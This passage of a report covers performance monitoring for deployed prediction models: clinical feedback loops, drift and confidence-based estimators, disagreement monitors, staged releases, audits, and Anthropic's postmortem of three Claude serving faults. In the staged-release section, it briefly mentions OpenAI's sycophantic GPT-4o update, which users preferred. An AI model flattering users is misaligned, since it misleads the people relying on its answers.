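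After deployment, the hospital can no longer observe the 10%, so it has to estimate the model's effect from how many extra patients are treated and how much the treatment helps them. If all 150 alerts led to extra treatment, which lowered the risk of shock by an average of 48 percentage points, the effect is 0.15 × 48, or 7.2 points. If the hospital wrongly estimated the benefit at 38 points, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 43%. This error would be close to zero where the model can't increase the amount of treatment, for example in a full intensive care unit, where it changes only who gets a bed.

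In simulations with a million artificial patients, the formula gave values close to the true ones. To use it, a hospital needs accurate treatment records and a good estimate of the treatment's effect. The hospital must also account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and it can't test whether it has done so. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

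### Monitoring untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid estimating the extra treatment's effect by monitoring only patients who received standard care, whose outcomes the extra treatment can't have changed. Overall accuracy for these patients would still be misleading, because clinicians give extra treatment mainly to patients with high predicted risk. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor *calibration*, the match between predicted risk and how often the outcome occurs. If the model gives a group of these patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should have the outcome, however many high-risk patients received extra treatment.

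This works under either of two assumptions. *Conditional exchangeability* means that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values for any other factors in the monitor, would have done equally well under standard care. *Time-constant selection bias* allows them to differ, as long as the difference stays constant. Suppose clinicians spot the sicker patients in the 20% group and treat them, so only 15% of the untreated ones have the outcome. If the whole group's risk then rises by five percentage points, the rate among the untreated rises from 15% to 20%, and a comparison over time still shows the correct change.

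Their detector is a version of CUSUM that adds up the gaps between actual and expected outcomes. It recalculates the alarm threshold as patients arrive, using simulated outcomes in which nothing has changed, so the threshold can allow for shifts in who goes untreated and for uncertainty about the baseline. With too little baseline data, the detector still raised more false alarms than intended.

In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This heavy reliance on the model delayed detection substantially when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them were left untreated. It made little difference when the change also affected low-risk patients. In another simulation, clinicians began to give more weight to information the model lacked just as the model got worse. This broke the second assumption,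 and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and monitored it from mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, though the chart suggested that the change had begun that May. Possible causes they name are new practices in giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus on patients' health. The study was retrospective, so the model's predictions had not influenced anyone's treatment. It therefore tested the detector on real changes in care, but without a real feedback loop.

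### Choosing what to monitor

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several measures for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. A clinician who sees the prediction either books a follow-up appointment or sends the patient home without one. The researchers tested each measure in the table on two kinds of simulated data, one in which clinicians chose freely and one in which their choice was partly random.

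| What the hospital monitors | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Easy to interpret | Can miss a decline in a small group |
| Predictive values in chosen groups | Can find a decline in one of those groups | Needs more baseline data |
| Overconfident risk predictions in any group | Most sensitive | May reveal only that the model was badly calibrated from the start |

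For predictive values, the detector uses the same kind of weights as Yasui and colleagues' correction for late conversions, but bases them on the probability of the treatment that the patient received. When clinicians follow the model closely, some of these probabilities come close to zero and the weights become very large. The check for overconfidence doesn't need the weights.

A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change in the whole population, but partly because measured performance had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. The check for overconfidence detected changes most reliably among the methods that allowed for treatment.

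Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without one. Most patients normally had no appointment, so in the second case randomisation moved some of them out of the group in which the change had occurred. For this hospital model, Feng and colleagues favoured using ordinary records to check for overconfidence. This check requires conditional exchangeability but not randomisation.

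### Withholding the system from some patients

A hospital can also hide the model's scores for a random group of patients, who receive the usual care. Their outcomes show, without any correction, how good the predictions are. In the sepsis example, hiding the scores for 10% of patients would silence 15 alerts a month. Eight would be correct, and acting on those eight would have prevented about seven cases of shock.

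Now suppose the model gets worse, as before, and only five of the 15 silent alerts are correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 silent alerts, the Lorden bound gives a detection delay of about 85 silent alerts, or nearly six months. During that time, about 25 patients would go into shock that an alert could have prevented. Monitoring the patients who get no alert, with false alarms just as far apart, would detect the same decline in about three weeks without withholding any alerts. But this method can't distinguish a worse model from a general rise in sepsis, and it won't detect the decline if the model only raises more false alerts.

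The ethical objection is mainly about these extra cases of shock. Ansari and colleagues argue that once a tool is part of normal care, patients without its output may be at risk or may unfairly receive fewer resources. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals depended on them for clinical care.

One reply is that a hospital often doesn't know whether its system helps. Balcarcel and colleagues criticise the rush to build models into health records as if this carried no risk, and suggest trials that randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to work with or without the model. Such trials are expensive and can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. Another reply is that without a comparison group, a fault may go unnoticed and harm everyone. This second argument is weaker where a less harmful method would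 find the same fault.

The comparison group doesn't have to be permanent, either. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test of whether predictions change outcomes. An operator can repeat the test at intervals, using a limited number of cases each time. The objection is strongest when a system has a proven benefit and a missed alert could be fatal. It is weaker when the choice is about a follow-up appointment. It is also weaker in lending, where a random exception gives the applicant a loan, though a default could hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

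Some comparisons need no random assignment. Ansari and colleagues' derivation relies on the model having no effect on patients who would get the same treatment with or without it. A hospital could ask doctors to record their decision before they see the score, and then monitor the patients for whom the score did not change that decision. Recording the decision first takes time in an emergency, and this approach leaves out the patients for whom the model matters most.

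Hospitals that treat everyone above a fixed predicted risk can use a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares patients just above and just below the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, patients with predicted risks of 9.9% and 10.1% should be nearly alike except for their treatment. The comparison gives little evidence about patients far from the threshold, and it fails if clinicians adjust the inputs to get the treatment they want. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) extends the method to cases where models and thresholds change over time and earlier patients' outcomes influence later patients' treatment.

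### Retraining on the system's own results

Retraining can build these distortions into the next model. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough to save these patients, but the hospital can't learn this from its data because none of them received it.

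The model's predictions for these patients would look more accurate than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the more general point that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that a loss of discrimination (the ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients) may be a sign that its use helps them.

With sepsis alerts, retraining could have the opposite effect. After successful treatment, only 5% of patients with an alert go into shock. A new model trained on these records without accounting for the treatment could rate such patients as low risk and stop raising alerts for them. Without early treatment, about 80 of those 150 patients would go into shock.

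Retraining on approved loans gives the lender no new information about the farm workers. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model accepts only people with one value of its input, and all of them have the same outcome. The new data then contain no example that could correct the model. If the lender also recalculates its baseline from approved loans after each retraining, the baseline will be 95% every time. The random exceptions would supply the missing cases for both retraining and the baseline.

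Retraining can also make an alarm less likely by restoring the model's performance before the detector has enough evidence to raise one. In one of Feng and colleagues' 2022 simulations, a large change set off the alarm a median of 80 observations later when the model kept retraining. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, because the model had often recovered first.

The lack of an alarm in their nausea example is harder to interpret. They retrained the model after every ten observations, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Because this left fewer patients for monitoring, collecting the baseline took from July 2019 to October 2020. That period includes May 2020, when the chart for the original, unchanged model had begun to rise. The retrained model may have adapted well, or the monitor may have missed the change because its baseline already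 included it.

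## Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

A team that waits months for outcomes still has the inputs, the model's predictions and their probabilities on the day the system runs. Several methods use these to judge whether performance has changed. The simplest ones test whether the inputs have changed. Others average the model's estimated probabilities of being correct, or measure how much several models disagree. These methods can produce a result within hours, but only by assuming that something else has stayed the same.

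### Testing for changed inputs

An input test compares recent inputs with older ones, usually from a period when the system worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature, such as the length of a message. For each length, it compares the share of old messages up to that length with the share of new ones, and the result is the largest gap. If 80% of old messages and 50% of new ones have 100 words or fewer, the largest gap is at least 30 percentage points.

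The *population stability index* (PSI) divides the feature into bands and adds up the differences between them:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the email example from the first section, the share of short messages fell from 80% to 50% and the share of long ones rose from 20% to 50%. The PSI is −0.3 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.42. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that financial firms commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this rule of thumb has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

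The PSI is 0.42 whether or not the sorter makes more errors on long messages, so it can't distinguish the harmful version of this drift from the harmless one. When the company moves refunds to a new returns team, the sorter makes more errors but the PSI is zero. Input tests failed for the same reason in Lafrance and colleagues' mental-health simulation.

Large samples produce more harmless alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on two samples of 100 messages raises an alarm at a gap of about 19 percentage points. With 100,000 messages in each sample, 0.6 points is enough, so a busy system can trigger an alarm over a trivial difference. A team that tests 50 features separately at this level will also average 2.5 false alarms per check.

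Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore treat changed data and worse performance as separate questions, each with its own statistical test. Their subject is predictive models in medicine, and they cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their data test checks whether the old and new cases come from the same distribution. Their performance test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital sets based on how large a fall would matter clinically.

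Suppose a model was right in 90% of 1,000 cases before deployment, and the hospital using it tolerates a fall in accuracy of two percentage points. If the model is right in 87% of the next 1,000 cases, the measured fall is three points, but chance could easily account for the extra point. At the 5% significance level, the measured fall would have to reach about 4.4 points to show that the true fall exceeds two. A hospital can also test against a fixed minimum, such as 85%, whatever the model's accuracy was before.

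In their scheme, the hospital first tests whether the data has changed, and tests performance only if it has. The performance tests need outcomes, and so does the test for a change in the relation between inputs and answers. A hospital without outcomes can therefore run only the input test, which would miss a change like the company's new returns team, so the hospital would never go on to examine performance.

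Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether the pattern of right and wrong predictions across kinds of patients has changed. This can reveal a decline in one group that an improvement in another cancels out, but it also needs outcomes. They admit that tests on many features at once need larger samples and often have little power to detect a change.

### Averaging the model's confidence

*Confidence-based performance estimation* estimates a model's performance from the probabilities it attaches to its predictions. Suppose a fraud model labels four payments as fraudulent, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the model is well calibrated, these are the chances that each label is right, so the expected accuracy is their average, 75%. Anywhere from none to all of the four labels could turn out to be right, but over 4,000 payments with the same mix of probabilities, true accuracy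 would usually be within about 1.3 percentage points of the estimate.

The same probabilities also give estimates of precision and sensitivity. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes how NannyML, an open-source software library, calculates them. Among the fraud model's four flagged payments, the expected counts are 3 true positives and 1 false positive. Suppose the model clears two more payments, giving them fraud probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The expected number of missed frauds is then 0.3. Estimated precision is 3/4, or 75%, and estimated sensitivity is 3/3.3, or 91%.

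Unlike an input test, this method can distinguish harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. If the email sorter gives short messages a 97% chance of being sorted correctly and long ones 92%, the move to longer messages correctly raises its estimated error rate from 4% to 5.5%. If it gives both 96%, the estimate correctly stays at 4%.

But the estimate depends entirely on the probabilities. The next table shows a case where fraudsters start to imitate a kind of payment the model already handles. The payments and their scores look the same as before, but more of the labels are wrong.

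| Stated chance of being right | Predictions | Right before the change | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 700 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| **True accuracy** | | 75% | 55% |
| **Estimated accuracy** | | 75% | 75% |

The estimate would still be 75% if true accuracy fell to 20% or rose to 95%. More payments would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. According to Solozobov, such estimates are typically too high when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

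A change in the inputs alone can also break calibration. Suppose half of the payments with a score of 0.8 come from phones, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half come from computers, where it is right 70% of the time. The score is well calibrated overall, because the model is right for 80% of these payments. If 90% of them later come from computers, the model is right for only 72%, but the score is still 0.8. A team can reduce this risk by checking calibration within slices of the data, such as each device type, as well as overall.

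*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the method to safety classifiers, using a separate small model to estimate the chance that each verdict is correct. It averages these chances separately for each kind of verdict, because an overall average could hide a decline in accuracy on a rare verdict. Each average is a sound estimate as long as the small model stays calibrated to current traffic, but that is only an assumption between recalibrations.

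### A test on fraud data

Solozobov tested several of these signals together on a public set of 590,540 online payments made over about six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored 52 input features and the model's scores and uncertainty over five further 30-day periods.

Solozobov altered the data in three ways and measured the model's performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

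| Change to the data | F1 in the first period | F1 in the last period | Periods in which the monitor detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.142 | – |
| Growing noise in three features | 0.179 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and a growing share of wrong labels | 0.171 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, features unchanged | 0.162 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The second row shows why an alarm about inputs is a poor guide to performance. In the first period, the noise pushed the feature signal to its worst possible value, although F1 was practically the same as without noise. By the last period the noise had done some harm, but the feature signal was already at its limit, so its reading was the same as when the noise was harmless.

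The zero in the bottom row follows from the design, because the experiment changed only the labels and the monitor never used them. It illustrates a limit of such monitors but doesn't measure how often fraud changes in this way. The relabelling also reduced fraud's share to 0.2% by the last period.

The perfect detection rates in the middle rows overstate how useful the monitor would be to a real bank. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the monitor's combined score differed by more than 0.05 from its score for the same period without the change. A real bank has no unaltered copy of last month's payments to compare with. The combined score also depends on how old and how complete the known outcomes are, so it fell from 0.75 to 0.29 even when nobody had altered the data, and a bank that watched only for a falling score would have seen one in every case.

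The experiment used one dataset, a deliberately simple model and artificial changes. It covered only three of the seven kinds of signal in Solozobov's framework. The untested ones include operational signals, such as complaints and how often staff override a decision, and disagreement between models.

### Disagreement among models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data didn't determine the answer. More disagreement than usual may therefore be a sign that the deployed model has become less reliable.

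*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a three-stage monitor called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

1. In *training*, the final layer of the model learns a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. The average over this range gives the main prediction, and random draws from it give alternative predictions.
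2. In *calibration*, the monitor takes a random sample of held-out inputs and makes 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. For each set, it calculates the share of inputs on which the alternative differs from the main prediction, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this with 1,000 samples to find out how much disagreement is normal.
3. In *deployment*, the monitor calculates the same maximum for a sample of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the values from calibration.

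Suppose each sample contains 50 inputs, and in 90% of the calibration samples the largest disagreement was on at most 12 of them. If the largest disagreement in a new sample is on 16 inputs, the monitor raises an alarm. It needs neither outcomes nor the original training data at this point, which helps a hospital that may not keep patient records for monitoring. But the team has to build the special final layer into the model, so it can't simply attach D3M to a system that another company runs.

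Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which a model was known to do worse on the new data. One model was trained to diagnose heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Another was trained to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, then applied to CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made to resemble it. The third was trained to detect cancer in tissue slides, then applied to slides from a different hospital. The table gives the average share of declines that D3M detected.

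| New inputs in each sample | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Two hundred inputs are few compared with the thousands of outcomes a detector may need to catch a small rise in the error rate, but the comparison isn't quite fair because moving to a different hospital is a large and sudden change. Results also varied greatly between runs when samples were small, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease with 50 inputs. Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, did better with 50 inputs on heart disease (82%) and photographs (83%), but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

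All three datasets contained a real decline, so these results can't show whether a method ignores harmless changes. A simple test that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones detected 98% of the changes in the heart data with 50 inputs, far more than D3M, even though it has no way of knowing whether a change does harm. (On the photographs it detected only 4%.)

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on hospital records from more than 200,000 patients, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. In one test, the model learned from older records and then received records from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The change in the records was harmless, as the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with. In another test, the model learned from patients aged 18 to 52 and then received growing numbers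 of patients over 85. Its performance clearly fell, and every method detected this.

The published detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset partly by how well D3M detected the decline. A hospital can't do that for a decline that hasn't happened yet. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is sensitive to its settings and noisier than other methods. They counted only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of samples of familiar data, a check that a hospital could also apply before deployment. At a 10% rate, a team that checks daily would still get an average of one false alarm every ten days.

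They prove guarantees for an idealised version with yes-or-no predictions. When the change creates no extra disagreement, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly above the chosen level. When the change does create extra disagreement, the number of inputs needed to detect it grows roughly as

1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between an alternative model and the main one, and ε is the main model's error rate on the original data. With an increase of 30 percentage points and an error rate of 5%, the value in brackets is 0.2. With an error rate of 10% it is 0.1, so detection takes about four times as many inputs. A more accurate model is thus easier to monitor.

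The guarantee has two limits. If the alternatives disagree with the main model at least as much on the old data as on the new, the monitor detects a decline hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many inputs it has. The proof also assumes that the rule for what counts as a right answer hasn't changed. If the email company trained a hundred sorters before it set up the returns team, they would all file refund requests under billing, so they would agree with one another and be wrong. Conversely, the alternatives may disagree about a new kind of message that the main model files correctly.

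### Reproducing the change on old data

Recorded inputs can change because users behave differently or because the software records their behaviour differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the cause matters, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. If customers listen less, more of them will probably cancel. If a software fault fails to match customers with their listening records, the data also show less listening, but the customers are no more likely to cancel.

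Leest and colleagues compared two established ways of estimating performance in this situation. *Importance weighting* takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In the email example, each old long message would count 2.5 times and each old short one 0.625 times, which gives the correct error rate of 5.5%. *Optimal transport* matches new cases with old ones and assumes that matched cases have the same outcomes. This suits changes caused by a fault in the records. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1.

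| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the listening records were missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same would have been more accurate than using either method.

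Leest and colleagues' own method reproduces both changes on old data whose outcomes are known. If customers' ages are now missing from 60% of records, the method deletes age from a similar share of the old records and fills the gaps as the live software would. It then weights the old cases to match the current customers, using only features that the fault hasn't affected. It runs the model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known outcomes.

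They tested it on 12 public benchmark datasets and on real data about subscription cancellations, trip durations and loan defaults. They added simulated faults to the data, such as missing fields, out-of-date records and changed categories. The next table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when data were missing.

| Method | 12 benchmark datasets | Cancelled subscriptions | Loan defaults |
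|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproducing the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproducing both changes | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the smallest error, but assuming no change gave a slightly smaller one for the F1 of the loan model with missing data. The method also had a considerable advantage in most of the experiments, because Leest and colleagues specified exactly which faults they had introduced. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the method's errors were larger, but still smaller than those of importance weighting as long as they specified at least one.

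A longer example followed the subscription model for 12 weeks, with outcomes arriving after 37 days. The method could estimate how much each repair would help. The size of a change in the data was a poor guide to what needed repair. In week 6, a fault affected a large share of customer profiles, but repairing it would have made little difference, while a changed list of payment types did much more harm. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1.

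The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The fall was in the real data before the researchers added any faults, and they don't know what caused it. For a subscription company, an alarm about this fall would probably have been the most important one of the 12 weeks.

### What has to stay the same

No method can remove this weakness. Suppose a bank receives the same payments in March and April, and its model gives them the same scores, but more of the payments it clears in April are fraudulent. Any calculation that uses only the payments and the scores gives the same answer for both months. It can be right for April only if it assumes something about how payments relate to fraud.

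The methods rely on different assumptions. Treating an input test as a measure of performance requires that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed, which Dolin and colleagues call "typically unverifiable in practice" without a separate test. Confidence-based estimation requires that the probabilities are still calibrated, and D3M requires that the rule for right answers has not changed. Leest and colleagues assume that customers who look alike on the unaffected features still behave as they did in the old data.

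How plausible these assumptions are depends on the system. A change in hospital equipment may alter the images a model receives without altering which patients have cancer. But fraudsters have a reason to make their payments look like everyone else's, so a bank should expect the relation between payments and fraud to change without warning. The bank may still want an input test to catch broken software, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as evidence that the model works.

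### Checking a proxy against late outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, a team can check its earlier performance estimates against them if it has stored each estimate and the predictions behind it. A bank that waits 60 days for fraud reports could compare its estimated accuracy for March with the true figure at the end of May. It could also check calibration by seeing whether about 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 were right.

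A small average error doesn't prove that a proxy is useful. If true accuracy stays between 94.5% and 95.5% for a year, a team could write down 95% every month without looking at any data and never be wrong by more than half a point. A useful proxy falls when accuracy falls, which is why Leest and colleagues' comparison with an assumption of no change is useful.

Real declines may be too rare to show how reliably the proxy detects them. Suppose accuracy fell seriously in three of the last 24 months and the proxy raised an alarm in two of those three. The estimated detection rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. A team can get more cases by comparing slices of the data, since accuracy may have fallen in one region and not in others. It can also simulate declines in old data, although this tests only the kinds of decline that somebody has thought of.

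A proxy can also be trained on outcomes that arrive late. Solozobov describes PRODEM, which Lebichot and colleagues presented in 2025 to detect degradation in credit-card fraud models. It uses a second model to predict how far performance has fallen from signals available before fraud reports arrive. Solozobov regards it as evidence that such estimates are feasible, but says that monthly estimates are too coarse for daily or weekly decisions, that other researchers can't access the Mastercard data behind it, and that the work doesn't establish how reliable the signals are. Such a model can learn only from past declines, so it would probably also miss a decline caused by a new type of fraud that leaves the signals unchanged.

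A proxy can also stop working after it has passed its checks. Dolin and colleagues mention hospitals that use returns within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. If better care after discharge delays many of these returns without preventing them, the 30-day count will fall and the hospital will seem to have improved. Such proxies therefore need repeated checks, as do user ratings.

These checks also depend on delayed outcomes. If the bank recalibrates its model on 1 June using complete reports, its newest evidence comes from payments made at the start of April. If it recalibrates monthly, by the end of June it is relying on a relation between scores and fraud that is about 90 days old. A proxy may reveal a change in the mix of payments on the same day, but the bank still has to wait for outcomes to detect a change in how payments relate to fraud if the payments themselves look the same.

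## Fixed tests, staged releases and random audits

An operator can also generate outcomes itself instead of waiting for them to emerge from customers' cases. It can ask the live service questions with known answers, release each change to a few users first, or pay experts to score a random sample of outputs. These methods give results within hours or days.

### Questions with known answers

A *fixed test* is a set of questions whose answers the operator knows. The operator sends them to the live system at regular intervals, by the same route as customers' requests. The operator can score the responses without waiting for outcomes or reading customers' data, and a change in the mix of users can't affect the score.

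Chance can affect the score on a fixed test. The website MarginLab gives Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, 50 programming tasks a day. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by frontpage, one participant called the site's daily significance threshold of ±14% meaningless. If the agent solves about half of the tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 13.9 percentage points, so a single day's score can reveal only a very large drop. A co-author of the widely used coding benchmark SWE-bench recommended 300 tasks and five or ten runs a day.

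Results from a whole month are more useful. The margin for 1,500 results is 2.5 points, or 3.6 points if the baseline also comes from 1,500 results. Another participant said the site showed a significant fall of about 4% over the past month, which is only just outside the larger margin.

Comparing results question by question reduces the noise. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15, and solves each of the other 15 half the time. Only those 15 tasks vary by chance, so the margin is 7.6 points instead of 13.9. To compare two versions of a system on the same questions, the operator needs roughly

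n = 7.84 × d/δ²

questions, where δ is the fall it wants to detect and d is the share of questions on which the two versions get different results. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% significance level. For a fall of three points, with different results on 15% of the questions, n is about 1,300. If each version had to answer a separate set of questions and the score fell from 70% to 67%, the operator would need about 3,750 questions for each.

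A fixed test catches changes that the operator makes to the system if they affect the kinds of question in the test, but it can't catch changes in the world that make its answer key out of date. When the email company moved refunds to a new returns team, the system could have kept scoring full marks on a test that still counted "billing" as the right answer. A small test can also miss a rare fault. If a fault affects a random 0.8% of requests, a run of 50 questions has a 67% chance of missing it.

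### Comparing a new version with the old one

In a *staged release*, or canary release, the operator gives a change to a small share of users and compares them with the rest over the same days. Both groups experience the same season, news and outages, so the operator doesn't need a stable baseline from the past.

Suppose the email company releases a new sorter that misfiles 7% of messages instead of 5%. The company has 1,000 messages a day and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

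| Share of messages that the new version handles | Messages it has to handle | Days | Extra misfiled messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,040 | 104 | 21 |
| 10% | 1,160 | 12 | 23 |
| 50% | 2,210 | 4.4 | 44 |

A 1% release takes nearly nine times as long as a 10% release to reveal this fault, and it prevents hardly any harm. But if the new version misfiled half of its messages, a 1% release would reveal the fault on the first day, after about five errors. A 50% release would cause about 250 errors that day. It therefore makes sense to start small and widen the release in stages.

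A staged release can't reveal a change in the world, because both groups get worse together. It can also end too soon, since some faults appear only after a user has returned to an old conversation several times. Operators therefore sometimes add a *soak period*, a minimum time that a change must spend at one stage. A staged release also depends on what operators measure. In OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, users approved of the worse version.

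### Sizing an audit

In a random audit, experts score a sample of real outputs. They can apply the current rules, notice new kinds of request, and object to faults that nobody thought to test for. For example, METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 code changes written by AI systems. The benchmark for these tasks counts a change as correct if it passes automated tests, but the maintainers could also reject it for breaking other code or being badly written. They would not have merged many of the changes that passed the tests.

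Expert time is expensive, so the size of the sample matters. If experts score 50 outputs a day and the operator accepts one false alarm per 100 days, the false-alarm interval is 5,000 outputs. For a rise in errors from 5% to 7%, the Lorden bound gives

n = ln 5,000/0.00377 = 2,260 outputs

or about 45 days. As before, this is a cautious figure. If the operator lowers the CUSUM threshold until false alarms really come every 100 days on average, the expected delay is about 11 days.

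| Outputs scored per day | Rise from 5% to 7%: Lorden bound | Same rise: lowered threshold | Rise from 5% to 10%: Lorden bound | Same rise: lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 26 days | 33 days | 10 days |
| 50 | 45 days | 11 days | 8 days | 3 days |
| 200 | 13 days | 4 days | 2 days | 1 day |

Reviewing 50 outputs a day at six minutes each takes an expert five hours. These figures also assume that the experts make no mistakes and that each detector is tuned to the exact size of the rise.

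Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a daily sample of 50 will include an affected request only once every two and a half days on average. The operator can sample more heavily from small slices of traffic, such as requests handled by a new model version or an unusual type of server, and give those outputs less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

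### A dated log of every change

A log of changes to the system can greatly shorten the search for the cause of a fall in quality, though it can't detect the fall itself. It should include changes that nobody regards as a new version of the model, such as a different default setting, an edited instruction or a new rule for distributing requests among servers.

CUSUM gives a rough starting date for the search, because a fall probably began soon after the sum was last at zero. In the example with 17 outputs, the alarm came at output 17 and the sum was last at zero after output 12. If a company makes ten changes a week and can date a fall to a three-day period, it has about four changes to examine. It can then undo them one at a time and repeat a fixed test after each.

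Customers also benefit from a log of changes, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a dated one for Claude Code. But customers see only the changes the operator chooses to list, and a fault is something the operator didn't know it had introduced.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models. The faults overlapped for several days.

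The *routing fault* sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. The *character fault* occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program.

The *token-selection fault* came from an approximate method that Anthropic's software used to find the most probable next tokens quickly. In some configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a related problem, which happened to hide this fault too. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

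| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins and affects about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Early August | Some users start to report worse answers |
| 25–26 August | Anthropic introduces the character and token-selection faults |
| 29 August | A routine change in load balancing sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints rise sharply |
| 31 August | The routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour |
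| 2 September | Anthropic removes the character fault |
| 4 September | Anthropic starts to release the routing repair and removes the token-selection fault from Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic removes the token-selection fault from Opus 3 |
| 16–18 September | The routing repair reaches the remaining platforms |

The routing fault lasted 30 days before the repair began. Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints. The character fault lasted eight days on Sonnet 4. On Opus 4.1 it lasted 56.5 hours, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. He thought the case notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

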